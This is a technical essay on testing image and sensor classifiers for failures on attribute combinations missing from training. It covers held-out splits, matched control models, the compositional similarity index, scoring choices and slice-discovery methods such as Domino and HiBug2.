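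The theorem has four conditions. The representation must be additive in all cells, including untested ones. The parts must span 2n − 1 dimensions (19 for the digit grid), so that no mixture of colour parts can reproduce a digit part. Every training cell must hold the same number of images. The training cells must follow the wrap-round layout described above.

Suppose the digits 0 to 4 appear only in five of the colours and the digits 5 to 9 only in the other five. Each value then has five partners, but no chain of parallelograms links the two blocks, so the position of a 7 in the first block's colours remains undetermined. Conversely, one row and one column of the grid are enough to fix every cell. For example, training on every digit in blue and a 3 in every colour covers 19 cells, and most values appear in only one of them. The number of partners per value is therefore a rough guide at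 best, and a developer should also check that the combinations connect.

The theorem also takes the representation as given. Networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only when training covered more than about three-quarters of the grid, which left few cells to fill in. At moderate coverage, from about a quarter of the grid, a new final layer trained on all the combinations could predict both attributes almost perfectly from the representation. The network's own accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60 to 80 per cent, because its original final layer could not reliably use that information for new pairs.

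So the theorem matters most for representations learned from other, much larger datasets. The same paper tested its recipe, with two combinations per value, on pretrained models including CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels. For several attributes, the best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on unseen combinations. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation, though neither was perfect. Accuracy still rose with coverage. On the invented shapes, a small network trained on top of a large DINO model improved from 70 to 95 per cent accuracy when the share of combinations in training rose from 25 to 93 per cent.

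Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured how additive pretrained representations are. They estimated each attribute value's contribution by averaging the representations of all images with that value, then added the contributions back together. Their additivity score is the share of the variation that these sums accounted for, with 1 meaning perfect additivity. CLIP, DINO and the similar SigLIP family scored about 0.4 to 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a network with random weights. They also trained a simple classifier for each attribute on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested it on other combinations. Models with higher additivity scores were more accurate. This correlation across models does not prove that additivity caused the higher accuracy, but it is what we would expect from the parallelogram argument.

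A network can also fail because of how its outputs are defined. Abramov (2026), in *Complexity Induction*, trained a small network on pictures of three shapes in four colours, leaving out two of the 12 combinations. The network had one output for each combination instead of separate outputs for shape and colour. It was more than 99 per cent accurate on the other ten combinations and never gave a held-out answer. Each combination is a separate class in this design, so if no training image is a red circle, training only lowers the score for "red circle".

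He then froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer with softened labels, so that a picture of a red triangle also counted slightly towards "red circle". Average accuracy on the two held-out combinations rose from zero to 77 per cent. When he held out a different pair, it reached only 41 per cent, because the retrained layer recognised 74 per cent of green circles but only 10 per cent of blue triangles. The softened labels contained information about which classes share a colour or a shape, so the network did not generalise unaided. The experiment still shows that a total failure on a missing combination can come mostly from the last layer, and that accuracy can differ greatly between two combinations missing from the same grid. It was a small study, with 12 synthetic classes and a single author.

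### The familiar partner

The best evidence on what a classifier answers when given a combination missing from its training data comes from smell recognition. An electronic nose is a set of gas sensors, and a classifier uses their combined response to identify what is in a sample. SmellNet is a public collection of such recordings, covering 12 food ingredients alone and in mixtures of two or three. Liu and Zhu (2026) used its 731 training recordings in *Where Mixture Recognition Fails*. Of these, 147 are of pure ingredients and 557 are of pairs.

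Liu and Zhu divided these recordings in three ways. Each division held out every recording of seven or eight ingredient combinations, at any mixing ratio, but kept all the pure recordings in training, so the ingredients were familiar and only the combinations were new. On each division they trained four types of network (a plain multilayer network, a convolutional network, a recurrent LSTM network and a transformer) three times each, without telling the networks how many ingredients a sample held. The standard training procedure averages recordings to create artificial mixtures, and some of these imitate the held-out combinations, which slightly weakens the separation between training and test data. Liu and Zhu kept this step because it is part of the released procedure. They still count the held-out combinations as unseen, since the artificial mixtures are blends of sensor signals and not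 recordings of physical mixtures.

On mixtures of two ingredients, the network's first-ranked ingredient was present in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, about four times the rate for a random guess. Its second-ranked ingredient was present in 16 to 25 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a random guess. The networks named both ingredients in 1.5 to 7.2 per cent of mixtures.

After finding one ingredient, however, the networks tended to add another that they had seen with it in training. Suppose a network ranks almond first, and almond occurred in training with four of the other 11 ingredients. A random second choice would complete a familiar pair 36 per cent of the time. Liu and Zhu found that networks completed familiar pairs 2.1 to 2.2 times as often as chance. Every familiar pair was a wrong answer, since none of the tested pairs occurred in training.

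SmellNet's scoring rule hides how many mixtures a classifier gets wrong. It takes as many of the classifier's top choices as the sample has ingredients and reports the share that are correct. If the sample is pear and garlic and the answer is garlic and almond, the score is 50 per cent. The score drops because pear is missing, with no extra penalty for the false almond. A classifier that identifies half the ingredients in every mixture scores the same as one that identifies all the ingredients in half the mixtures and none in the rest. Under this rule, the four networks recovered 41 to 44 per cent of the ingredients, but their answers included at least one absent ingredient in 90 to 96 per cent of the mixtures.

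Liu and Zhu also tested whether the type of network or the frequency of ingredients explained the failures. All four networks failed on the same ingredients, so the type of network made little difference. Almond, mango and clove ranked among the top two predictions in 62 to 82 per cent of the pairs that contained them, while pear, strawberry and garlic never did. Rarity doesn't explain this, since garlic occurs in more training recordings (110) than mango (96). Lowering the scores of frequent ingredients to compensate for any bias improved second choices but worsened first choices by more.

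Results on pure recordings suggest two kinds of failure. Liu and Zhu measured how often a recording that contains an ingredient scores above one that doesn't; guessing would give 50 per cent. For pear this was 89 per cent in pure recordings and 66 per cent in mixtures, and for strawberry it was 87 and 38, so these failures look compositional. For peach, garlic and apple it was only 56 to 70 per cent even in pure recordings, so mixing is not their main problem. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for pure recordings come from a simple statistical model and those for mixtures come from the four networks.

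SmellNet also has an official test set that is meant to contain only new combinations. Liu and Zhu ran it once, after fixing their analyses, and found that four of its 16 combinations occur in the training data at other mixing ratios. Separating the pairs gives this picture:

| Official test set, pairs only | 48 recordings of combinations in training | 134 recordings of new combinations |
|---|---|---|
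| First choice present | 69–84% | 13–33% |
| Both ingredients named | 19–29% | at most 1.2% |

On the new combinations, the networks' bias towards familiar pairs was about as strong as before, at 1.8 to 2.4 times chance. They also ranked clove, the second most frequent ingredient in training, first for 22 to 40 per cent of all the pairs, although none contained it. Coriander is easy to recognise when pure and had two partners in training, almond and orange, but the networks almost never found it in the test set, where it came with four other partners. Under the two-partner theorem, two partners are enough only if the ingredients' effects on the sensors add up, and one ingredient can mask or distort the sensors' response to another.

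However, the gap in the table overstates the effect of novelty, because all four familiar combinations contain almond, which the networks also detect easily in new mixtures. Sensor drift may add to the gap. The session labels suggest that each recipe was recorded in one batch over a period of about 45 days, and the readings changed over that time. A combination left out of training may therefore also have unfamiliar sensor readings.

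### Where models did fill in the cell

Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, tested three pretrained models on computer-drawn cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones in eight colours. CLIP turns the image and caption into separate representations and compares them, while ViLT processes them together. The third model, a diffusion classifier, uses an image generator to classify images. It adds noise to the image, tries to remove the noise under each candidate caption, and picks the caption that helps most. Pearson and colleagues trained each model further on some of the 32 colour–shape pairs and tested it on others. The training pairs included every colour and every shape but left out some combinations, such as red cubes.

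In one experiment, the image showed a single object and the model chose among all 32 labels. In another, it showed two objects and the model chose among five labels, one of which described an object in the image. Two of the wrong labels swapped the objects' properties, such as "yellow cone" and "cyan cube" for a yellow cube beside a cyan cone. The table gives accuracy after the extra training.

| Model | One object, trained pairs | One object, unseen pairs | Two objects, trained pairs | Two objects, unseen pairs |
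|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.6% | 91.2% | 75.4% | 23.4% |
| ViLT | 94.7% | 77.2% | 99.9% | 83.5% |
| Diffusion classifier | 97.2% | 99.5% | 51.9% | 73.0% |

On images with one object, CLIP lost little accuracy on unseen pairs and the diffusion classifier lost none. ViLT mislabeled gray cylinders as "gray cube", a pair it had seen in training. With two objects, ViLT did best and CLIP's accuracy fell almost to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

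The swapped labels alone do not explain CLIP's fall, because they appeared with trained pairs too. In an easier version, with one correct label and two wrong ones that all named unseen pairs, CLIP scored 80.2 per cent on unseen pairs and 90.4 on trained ones. With the harder list, it scored 57 points lower on unseen pairs and 15 lower on trained ones. Before the extra training, CLIP scored 34.3 per cent on unseen pairs with the harder list, so the training lowered that score while raising its score on trained pairs from 21.6 to 75.4. It seems to have learned to favour the labels it was trained on.

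The one-object successes also need careful interpretation, because "unseen" here means unseen in the extra training. CLIP had already learned from a vast number of captioned web images, which surely included red cubes, and it scored 87.4 per cent on the unseen pairs before Pearson and colleagues trained it. The diffusion classifier is stronger evidence of transfer, since training on other pairs raised its accuracy on the unseen ones from 60.0 to 99.5 per cent.

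### From "missing" to "failing"

Testers often assume that a classifier will fail on combinations missing from its training data, which is reasonable only when coverage is low. On the ten-by-ten grid of digits, accuracy on the missing cells averages 95 per cent once each value has met eight of its ten partners. The assumption is also doubtful for the ten random pairs that Martin and colleagues removed and counted as failures, since each value kept nine partners on average. If their smaller network behaves anything like ResNet-50, it classifies most of the removed pairs correctly, and an agent that reports only real failures will appear to have missed them.

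The average does not, however, show that the classifier does well on any particular missing combination. When each value appears with eight partners in training, 20 combinations are missing. If these are equally common in the test set, a mean accuracy of 95.1 per cent could come from 100 per cent on nineteen of them and 2 per cent on the other. Abramov's results of 10 per cent on blue triangles and 74 per cent on green circles suggest that such unevenness is realistic.

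It can be hard to tell which combinations are missing from training. For a fine-tuned model, "the training data" may mean the last few thousand images or all the images used in earlier training. A developer can fairly easily list the combinations absent from a small labelled collection, but few people can do so for the web images used to train CLIP, so a combination that looks missing may have appeared in training many times.

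When a classifier fails on a combination missing from its training data, the gap may not be the cause. On the official SmellNet test, the networks correctly identified both ingredients in fewer than 30 per cent of the pairs whose combinations they had trained on. Garlic is hard to recognise even on its own. If garlic mixtures fail and are missing from the training set, a developer could record several hundred of them and still get the same errors.

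## Tests that separate compositional failure from overall accuracy

A developer who finds that a classifier fails on garlic mixtures, and that the training set has none, still doesn't know whether the gap in the data caused the failure. The usual test set, a random split of the same data, doesn't help because it has the same gap. Suppose a classifier is trained on 90 of the 100 cells of the digit grid, and scores 98 per cent on new images from those cells but 62 per cent on images from the other ten. The test set contains only the 90 training cells, so test accuracy is 98 per cent.

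A test set with equal numbers of images from all 100 cells gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 62 = 94.4 per cent. This is lower, but a classifier that scores 94.4 per cent in every cell would get the same result. To detect the failure, the tester has to report accuracy on the ten unseen cells separately from the other 90, and preferably for each unseen cell, since their average may hide large differences.

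### A second model as the control

Accuracy is 36 points lower on the unseen cells than on the others, but these cells might be hard for any classifier, as a brown digit on a brown background is. To check, the tester trains a control model in the same way on the same number of images, including images from those ten cells. Both models then classify the same new images.

| | 90 cells | 10 cells | All 100 cells |
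|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the ten cells | 98% | 62% | 94.4% |
| Control trained on all 100 cells | 98% | 97% | 97.9% |

The control scores 35 points higher on the ten cells. This difference is the compositional gap, the accuracy lost because the cells were missing from training. The control also scores one point lower on the ten cells than on the other 90, because the ten are slightly harder. If the control had scored 64 per cent on them, the gap would be only two points, and collecting thousands of images of those cells would barely improve accuracy. We could answer the question about garlic with the same kind of control.

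The two models should be trained on the same number of images. With 54,000 each, the model trained without the ten cells gets 600 images of each of the other 90 cells, and the control gets 540 images of each of the 100 cells. The tester could instead give both models 600 images per cell, but the control would then have 60,000 images, and some of its advantage might come from the extra data. With equal totals, the control gets a tenth fewer images of each of the 90 shared cells, and its score on those cells shows whether that mattered. The test images must stay out of both training sets.

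The 35-point gap measures the total effect of leaving the cells out, including any accuracy lost because their absence strengthened a shortcut.

Both scores are also uncertain. With 20 test images per cell, the sampling error on a 35-point gap is about seven points either way. Retraining the same network from different random starting values can change the result far more. Camposampiero and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 five times to name the shape and size of simple figures, with some shape–size pairs missing from training. Its mean accuracy on the missing pairs was 10.79 per cent, and the standard error across runs was also 10.79. The two figures are equal only when a single run accounts for the whole average, so one network reached about 54 per cent and the other four scored practically zero. A tester who trained the network once would most likely have concluded that it never handles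 such pairs, but could have concluded that it often does. Both the model and its control therefore need several training runs.

### How far a test cell lies from the training data

Camposampiero and colleagues start from a strict definition, in which training and test data share no combination of the attributes that the classifier has to report. If the task is to name an object's size, shape and colour, a small blue cube is a new combination only if the training data had no small blue cubes, whatever the wall or floor around them.

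The definition doesn't specify how new the combination must be. With five attributes, a test image qualifies whether it shares four values with its closest training image or only one. Some earlier studies had used the easier version and others the harder one, so their accuracies were not comparable. To fix this, Camposampiero and colleagues add a compositional similarity index, c. In compositional tests, c lies strictly between 0 and I, the number of attributes, and each test combination shares at least c and at most I − 1 values with the closest training combination. At c = 0, some test images have attribute values that never occur in training. At c = I, no combination is missing from training, and the test is an ordinary one.

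A small example shows how their procedure builds such a split. The grid has three digits (1, 3 and 7), three digit colours (blue, red and cyan) and three backgrounds (white, grey and navy), for a total of 27 cells. For c = 1, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Mark some values of each attribute. Here the marked values are 7, cyan and navy.
2. List every group of c + 1 attributes. With c = 1 these are the three pairs: digit and digit colour, digit and background, digit colour and background.
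3. Take each group in turn and remove from training every cell that has marked values on all the attributes in the group. The pair of digit and digit colour removes cyan 7s on all three backgrounds. The pair of digit and background removes blue 7s and red 7s on navy, since cyan 7s on navy have already gone. The pair of digit colour and background removes cyan 1s and cyan 3s on navy.
4. Use the seven removed cells as the test set and the other 20 for training.

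For c = 2, the only group is all three attributes, so the procedure removes only cyan 7s on navy backgrounds. For c = 0, each attribute is its own group, so the procedure removes every 7, every cyan digit and every digit on a navy background.

| c | Training cells | Test cells | Smallest thing missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 19 | a single value, such as 7 |
| 1 | 20 | 7 | a pair, such as a cyan 7 |
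| 2 | 26 | 1 | a triple, the cyan 7 on navy |

The last column is probably the easiest way to understand the index. At index c, training contains every combination of c values, and each test cell contains a combination of c + 1 values that is missing from training. A network that has learned "cyan 7" as a single pattern can succeed at c = 2 but not at c = 1, so Camposampiero and colleagues treat c = 1 as the real test of whether a network represents attributes separately.

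The index gives the minimum overlap with training, and most test cells overlap more. Of the seven test cells at c = 1, six share two of their three values with a training cell, and the cyan 7 on navy shares only one. The imbalance is greater in larger grids. In Shapes3D, a collection of drawings of solid objects in coloured rooms, the values marked for c = 1 put about 43 per cent of all combinations in the test set. About two-thirds of those share four of their five values with a training combination, and roughly one in 250 shares only one. An average over the whole test set hardly reflects the least familiar cells, so testers interested in them have to score them separately.

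The main practical advantage of the index is that it requires training only one model, whatever the number of attributes. The older approach removes combinations of two attributes at a time and trains a new model for each pair, so six attributes require 15 models. The two approaches ranked the types of network in much the same order, though accuracy was 11.6 points lower on average with the index. Camposampiero and colleagues expected a drop because they removed about 40 per cent of the data instead of 10 per cent, and because a test cell could combine many more than two attributes.

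### Accuracy at each value of the index

They used six datasets with known attributes. dSprites, I-RAVEN, Shapes3D and CLEVR contain simple drawn or rendered shapes. Cars3D has renderings of 183 types of car from different angles, and MPI3D has photographs of objects on a robot arm. They marked more values as c rose, which kept the training share near 60 per cent. Their 5,000 or more models ranged from plain multilayer networks to recent convolutional networks and transformers.

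The table gives results for ResNet-18, a small image network, averaged over three runs. An answer counts as correct only if every attribute is right. The third column gives accuracy in the c = 1 runs on new images of combinations that appeared in training.

| Collection | Attributes | Familiar | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 5 | 100.0% | 85.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | |
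| MPI3D | 6 | 99.3% | 41.6% | 55.6% | 95.0% | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| Cars3D | 3 | 92.9% | 33.9% | 51.0% | | | |
| CLEVR | 4 | 100.0% | 24.7% | 45.5% | 71.7% | | |
| dSprites | 4 | 100.0% | 21.4% | 86.7% | 97.9% | | |
| I-RAVEN | 3 | 100.0% | 11.3% | 17.5% | | | |

At c = 0, where some attribute values were missing from training entirely, the network scored zero on all six collections. At c = 1 it got between 11 and 86 per cent of test images entirely right, although its accuracy on familiar combinations was close to perfect on nearly all the collections. Accuracy mostly rises with c, so two studies that both claim to test "unseen combinations" can differ by 60 points on the same collection just because they split the data differently.

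MPI3D is the exception, with 95 per cent accuracy at c = 3 and 65.5 per cent at c = 4. Other networks also dropped on MPI3D, by 23 to 26 points for the best-performing ones of several types. The two splits differ in more than c, because keeping the training share constant meant marking different values at each step. The index c sets the size of the smallest missing combination, but accuracy also depends on which values are involved. For example, almost every type of network had trouble with missing pairs of shape and size across several datasets.

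The published tables do not report a matched control, which would be a model's accuracy on the test cells when training included them. The closest substitute is the c = I case, where training covers all combinations and almost every model was perfect. So for the drawn and rendered shapes, the test cells are probably easy, and most of the loss probably comes from leaving them out of training. That inference is weaker for Cars3D, where ResNet-18 gets 7 per cent of familiar combinations wrong.

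The appendix also shows some traps that apply to any test of this kind:

- A network can fail to train at all. On I-RAVEN, the mean accuracy of one network, WideResNet, fell from 34 per cent at c = 1 to 16 per cent at c = 2, as if the easier test were harder. But its mean accuracy on its own training data at c = 2 was only 33 per cent, because two of its three runs had learned nothing. The one that worked scored about 47 per cent on the test cells.
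- One held-out cell is a poor sample. Camposampiero and colleagues kept an extra combination out of training to use for validation. On dSprites at c = 1, ResNet-18 was perfect on this cell in every run and scored 21 per cent on the test cells.
- Choosing the checkpoint by test accuracy would have inflated results by about nine points in the experiments with one pair of attributes at a time, compared with choosing it on ordinary validation data. Choosing by accuracy on the extra held-out combination did slightly worse than ordinary validation.

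The collections are also tidier than most real data. To test messier conditions, Camposampiero and colleagues scrambled two attribute labels in 10 per cent of the MPI3D training images and removed the labels for two attributes. A ResNet-50 then scored 38, 58 and 75 per cent at c = 1, 2 and 3, so accuracy still rose with c despite moderate noise and some unlabelled attributes. The split needs reliable labels for the remaining attributes, which most photograph collections lack.

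### Whole answers and single attributes

Exact match counts an answer as right only if every attribute is right, while per-attribute accuracy scores each attribute separately. The two can differ widely. Suppose two networks each name the digit and the colour in 100 images of unseen combinations. The first always gets the colour right and gets the digit right half the time. The second gets both right on 50 images and both wrong on the rest. Both score 50 per cent by exact match, but their mean per-attribute accuracy is 75 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second.

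Exact-match accuracy can fall further below mean accuracy per attribute when there are more attributes, because one wrong attribute makes the whole answer wrong. If a network names each attribute correctly 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 73 per cent of whole answers right with three attributes and 53 per cent with six. In general, if exact-match accuracy is E and there are I attributes, mean accuracy per attribute can lie anywhere from E to 1 − (1 − E)/I. The 41.6 per cent on MPI3D at c = 1 is therefore compatible with 42 to 90 per cent per attribute, and the 11.3 per cent on I-RAVEN with 11 to 70 per cent.

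Exact match is a poor basis for comparing collections because they differ in how many attributes a classifier must get right. ResNet-18 has a far higher exact-match score on MPI3D than on I-RAVEN, even though MPI3D requires six correct answers and I-RAVEN only three. If errors were independent and equally common for every attribute, the scores would correspond to 86 per cent accuracy per attribute on MPI3D and 48 per cent on I-RAVEN, a larger difference than between the exact-match scores.

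Per-attribute scores have the opposite weakness, since they can hide a consistent error. A network that always gets one of five attributes wrong scores 80 per cent per attribute and zero by exact match. SmellNet's scoring rule similarly gave partial credit to answers that included an ingredient absent from the mixture. The most useful report of a compositional failure gives both scores on the unseen cells, for the model and for its control. If the gap between model and control is 35 points by exact match, and the per-attribute scores show that it comes entirely from the digit, the developer knows that cyan makes the network misread shapes but that the network still recognises cyan.

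### What separate first layers gained

The best networks in these experiments had a separate copy of the whole network for each attribute, so training on colour could not affect the copy that recognises shape. They beat the best ordinary type of network by 21 points on average, but they are several times as large, and each new attribute adds another copy.

Camposampiero and colleagues propose a compromise called an Attribute Invariant Network. Each attribute has its own first and final layers, and all attributes share the layers in between. The image passes through the shared layers once for each attribute. When training corrects an error in colour, it changes the shared layers and the colour layers but not the first layer for shape.

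The table gives accuracy at c = 1 on four of the collections, with ResNet-18 as the basis for all three designs.

| Collection | Ordinary network | Separate first and final layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Averaged over all the collections, the new design scored 23.4 points higher than the ordinary network, with 6 to 16 per cent more parameters. On CLEVR it matched the separate networks, and on MPI3D it recovered less than half of their advantage. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not guarantee that the shared layers keep attributes apart, and the network still gets only half of the unseen CLEVR combinations right. Because the training images were the same, the gain shows that a good part of the loss at c = 1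 depends on the network.

### A new split for aerial images, and a null result

A held-out split is easy to make when a program draws the images. In an existing collection, the tester has to find combinations that are common enough to test and can be removed from training while their individual attribute values still appear there. The October 2026 preprint *From Sound to Sense* did this for its aerial images, in which the model must draw a box around the object that a spoken query describes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

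*From Sound to Sense* used a list of 30 attribute words to extract every pair of attribute and object category from the 7,500 standard test queries. All of the 278 pairs except "brown ground track field" also occurred in training.

The new split holds out 17 pairs with 1,284 queries in total. Each held-out pair had to have between 15 and 500 queries. Each attribute and category could lose at most three pairs and had to keep at least two partners in training. For example, the split removes blue cars from training but keeps blue ships and red cars. In the first attempt, a bug let both models train on the full original training set, including the held-out pairs. *From Sound to Sense* discarded those results and retrained the models. Counting held-out pairs in the training data just before training starts would catch this mistake.

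*From Sound to Sense* compared two models on the held-out pairs. The first learned only from the correct boxes. The second had a larger speech component and had first learned to transcribe the queries into words. It got 41.59 per cent of boxes right, and the first model got 40.11 per cent. The paper describes this as no compositional penalty.

The phrase is easy to misread because the comparison is between two ways of training, and neither model had seen the held-out pairs. The comparison can show that learning to transcribe did not make the model much worse on new pairs. Testing whether either model is less accurate on these pairs because they are new would also require a model trained on them.

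The result is also inconclusive by the paper's own criteria. *From Sound to Sense* decided beforehand that an advantage of three points or more would mean that the benefits of transcription training carry over to new pairs, and that less than two points would mean they do not. It reports a margin of error of about 2.7 points, but that applies to a single accuracy score. For the difference between two scores on separate samples of this size, the margin is about 3.8 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −2.3 to +5.3 points. Both models answered the same queries, so a paired analysis might narrow this range, but the comparison would still rest on one training run per model.

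Transcription training also gave little benefit that could carry over to new pairs. Both models trained on a short schedule, and the one with transcription training was only two points ahead on validation queries about familiar pairs. Its advantage on the new pairs was nearly as large, at 1.5 points. A model trained for longer with the same method was 11 points ahead of its baseline on the standard validation set, so the same test with that model would be more informative.

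Both models scored about 12 points lower on the held-out pairs than on the validation queries used to monitor training. *From Sound to Sense* concludes that recombination is hard whichever way the model is trained. However, it also reports that scores on such monitoring queries are too high, by nearly six points in one comparison. On the full standard validation set, the model with transcription training scored 49.1 per cent, about 7.5 points above its 41.6 per cent on the held-out pairs.

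A model that reads the query as text provides a rough check on how much of that drop is due to novelty. It had trained on the standard split, which includes all 17 pairs and 901 of the 1,284 test queries. Its score still fell 6.6 points, from 73.1 per cent on validation queries to 66.5 per cent on the held-out pairs. Because this model had already seen the pairs, the drop must come from something else about these queries, such as small or crowded objects. If the same difficulty affects the speech models, novelty explains very little of their loss. This is only suggestive, because the text model differs from the speech models in its input and training schedule.

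A matched control would need to train on some of the queries about held-out pairs. The tester could split the 1,284 queries in half and train two controls, each on one half plus enough ordinary queries to keep the total at 26,090. Each control would then answer the half it had not seen, so all 1,284 queries would stay in the test. Even then, a gap of three points would be within the margin of error, and with only 17 pairs, one or two unusual ones could decide the result.

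### Swapped captions

When a model is trained on hundreds of millions of web images, a tester cannot choose the training combinations or afford to train a control model. The tester can still check whether the model attaches each attribute to the right object. Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) automated such a test for CLIP and similar models in *Auto-Comp*.

For an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, the test offers the model the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, "a blue cube and a red sphere". Both captions contain the same words, so a model that merely detects red, blue, a cube and a sphere can only guess, and will be right about half the time. The captions also have the same length and grammar, so the model can't pick the one that reads more naturally. With three objects, there are six ways to assign the colours, so guessing succeeds one time in six. For spatial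 relations between two objects, the test swaps the objects, so that "a chair on top of a table" becomes "a table on top of a chair".

A harder version also allows captions that repeat objects or colours, for example two red cubes. This gives 15 wrong captions for two objects and 728 for three. Sbrolli and colleagues found that all 20 models they tested, from the CLIP and SigLIP families, had trouble binding attributes to objects, and that the captions with repeats were especially confusing.

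Each test had two versions, one with objects on a white background and a plain caption, and one with a realistic scene and a more natural caption. The models did better with realistic scenes on spatial relations but worse on colours, so the conclusion about which skill is weaker would depend on the kind of image used.

The images come from an image generator that confuses colours and objects, so other models check each one. An object detector counts the objects, and a vision-language model answers questions such as what colour the monitor is. About 26,400 images passed from 100,000 captions of two coloured objects on a white background, and about 3,100 passed from 100,000 captions with three objects. Images with colours such as olive and magenta passed less often. The test set therefore has the fewest examples of the combinations the generator most often gets wrong, and average accuracy may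 be too high if the tested models do poorly on the same combinations.

A low score on swapped captions does not by itself show a compositional gap, because the training data may have contained plenty of red cubes and blue spheres. Images with a single coloured object provide a baseline by showing whether the model knows the colours at all. If the model does well on those images but still accepts the swapped caption, it recognises each colour but fails to connect it to the right object, and more examples of red cubes on their own are unlikely to help.

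## Finding weak and absent combinations in existing data

Every test in the previous section started with someone choosing which combinations to hold out or swap. A developer with a finished classifier and a pool of labelled data usually has no list of combinations to test. To find the combinations the classifier gets wrong, the developer can use a slice discovery method, which takes a labelled data set and a classifier's predictions and returns slices with high error. Coverage measures count the combinations in a data set to show which are missing, and they don't need a classifier.

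If every image were labelled with its digit, colour and background, finding the weak combinations would mostly require sorting and counting. Photograph collections rarely have such labels, so a slice discovery method has to find the attributes as well as the failures.

### Clusters first, descriptions afterwards

Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) works in three steps. It first runs every validation image through a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, so that a picture of a cyan 7 lies near the words "a cyan seven".

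It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that the images come from a fixed number of slices. Each slice has its own typical position in the space, mix of correct labels and mix of classifier answers. Fitting alternates between assigning images to slices and re-estimating the slices, until the fit stops improving. Because the model includes the labels and the answers, 7s that the classifier reads as 1s tend to end up in a different slice from 7s that it reads correctly, even if they look alike.

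A weight called γ sets how much the labels and the classifier's answers count relative to appearance. Suppose the classifier has misread a cyan 7 as a 1, and the image could belong to either of two equally large slices, both made up of 7s. Based on appearance, its density is 0.2 under slice A and 0.3 under slice B. The classifier answers "1" for 80 per cent of slice A and 5 per cent of slice B. With γ at 0, only appearance counts, and the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of B. With γ at 1, each density is multiplied by the slice's share of "1" answers, giving 0.16 and 0.015, and the odds are almost 11 to 1 in favour of A. A high γ therefore gives slices with similar errors that may have little else in common, while a low γ gives slices of similar images that the classifier may handle well.

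In the last step, Domino averages the positions of the images in a slice and subtracts the average position of the slice's most common class. For a slice of cyan 7s, this removes most of the information about the digit and leaves the color. Domino then picks the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known failures from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each has a data set, a classifier and at least one slice on which the classifier does badly. In some cases they made a subclass rare, at 1 to 10 per cent of its class. In others they tied the class to a second attribute, so that most pictures of birds also showed sky, or mislabelled up to 30 per cent of a subclass. Classifiers trained on these data could also have weak slices that nobody had planted, so in some test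 cases the researchers simulated the predictions instead and scattered all errors outside the planted slice at random.

Domino found the planted slice in 36 per cent of cases, 12 points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of slice. The scoring was generous because it counted only the returned slice that best matched the planted one, and only the ten highest-ranked images in that slice. A developer who doesn't know the answer has to work out which returned slice is the real one.

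Domino was least effective on the slices closest to compositional failures, those in which the class is correlated with a second attribute. On these slices, its mixture model did worse than a naive baseline that sorts images only by correct class and predicted class. A likely reason is that a strong shortcut already separates the errors. If a classifier relies on a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung, nearly all the collapsed lungs it classifies as healthy will be those without a drain, so no clustering is needed to separate them.

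### Attributes first, combinations afterwards

Clusters in CLIP's embedding space often mix several attributes, and their descriptions can be odd, such as "a photo of setup by banana", an example that *DebugAgent* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) repeats from earlier work. In *DebugAgent*, a language model instead proposes attributes and values first, then tags every image, and an algorithm searches the tags for weak combinations. Chen, Zhao and Xu also published the method at a conference that year under the name *HiBug2*, but the figures below come from the preprint.

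The language model, a version of GPT that accepts images, proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as its sharpness. It finds them by comparing pairs of images from the data set and by answering questions about what might make the task hard, such as which features could make two similar classes difficult to tell apart. It then sets a fixed list of values for each attribute, including "not visible", and assigns every image one value per attribute.

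The tags turn the photographs into a grid like that of the coloured digits. Twenty attributes with five values each give 4,750 pairs, 142,500 triples and about three million combinations of four. HiBug2 can reduce the search because an extra condition can never add images to a slice. If the validation set has eight cyan digits on navy, it has at most eight cyan 7s on navy. The algorithm starts with single values and drops any with fewer than ten images. It builds pairs only from the remaining values, and triples by joining two remaining pairs that share a value, so it skips most of the triples that could not reach ten images.

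Accuracy doesn't shrink steadily like this. In the earlier two-by-two table, each digit and each colour scored 80 per cent on its own, while their combinations scored 100 or 60. An algorithm that dropped values with unremarkable accuracy would have missed both failing pairs. Dropping by size is safe for compositional failures, as long as the validation set has at least ten images of each failing combination. That condition quickly becomes harder to meet as combinations include more attributes. If 10,000 images are spread evenly over six attributes with ten values each, every pair has 100 images, every triple has ten, and every combination of four has one.

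After the search, HiBug2 discards any slice on which the classifier does better than on a slice described by fewer of the same attribute values. The remaining slices can still have low accuracy because of just one value. If the classifier gets 50 per cent of cyan digits right and 49 per cent of cyan 7s, both slices can stay in the report, although accuracy is almost as low for cyan digits in general. To find compositional failures, a tester has to compare the accuracy on each slice with the accuracy expected from its separate values.

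Chen and colleagues report that the search ran about 115 times faster than brute force for three attributes and 510 times faster for four. For a brute-force search over 20 attributes with five values each, a 510-fold speedup would allow about two more attributes per combination in the same time.

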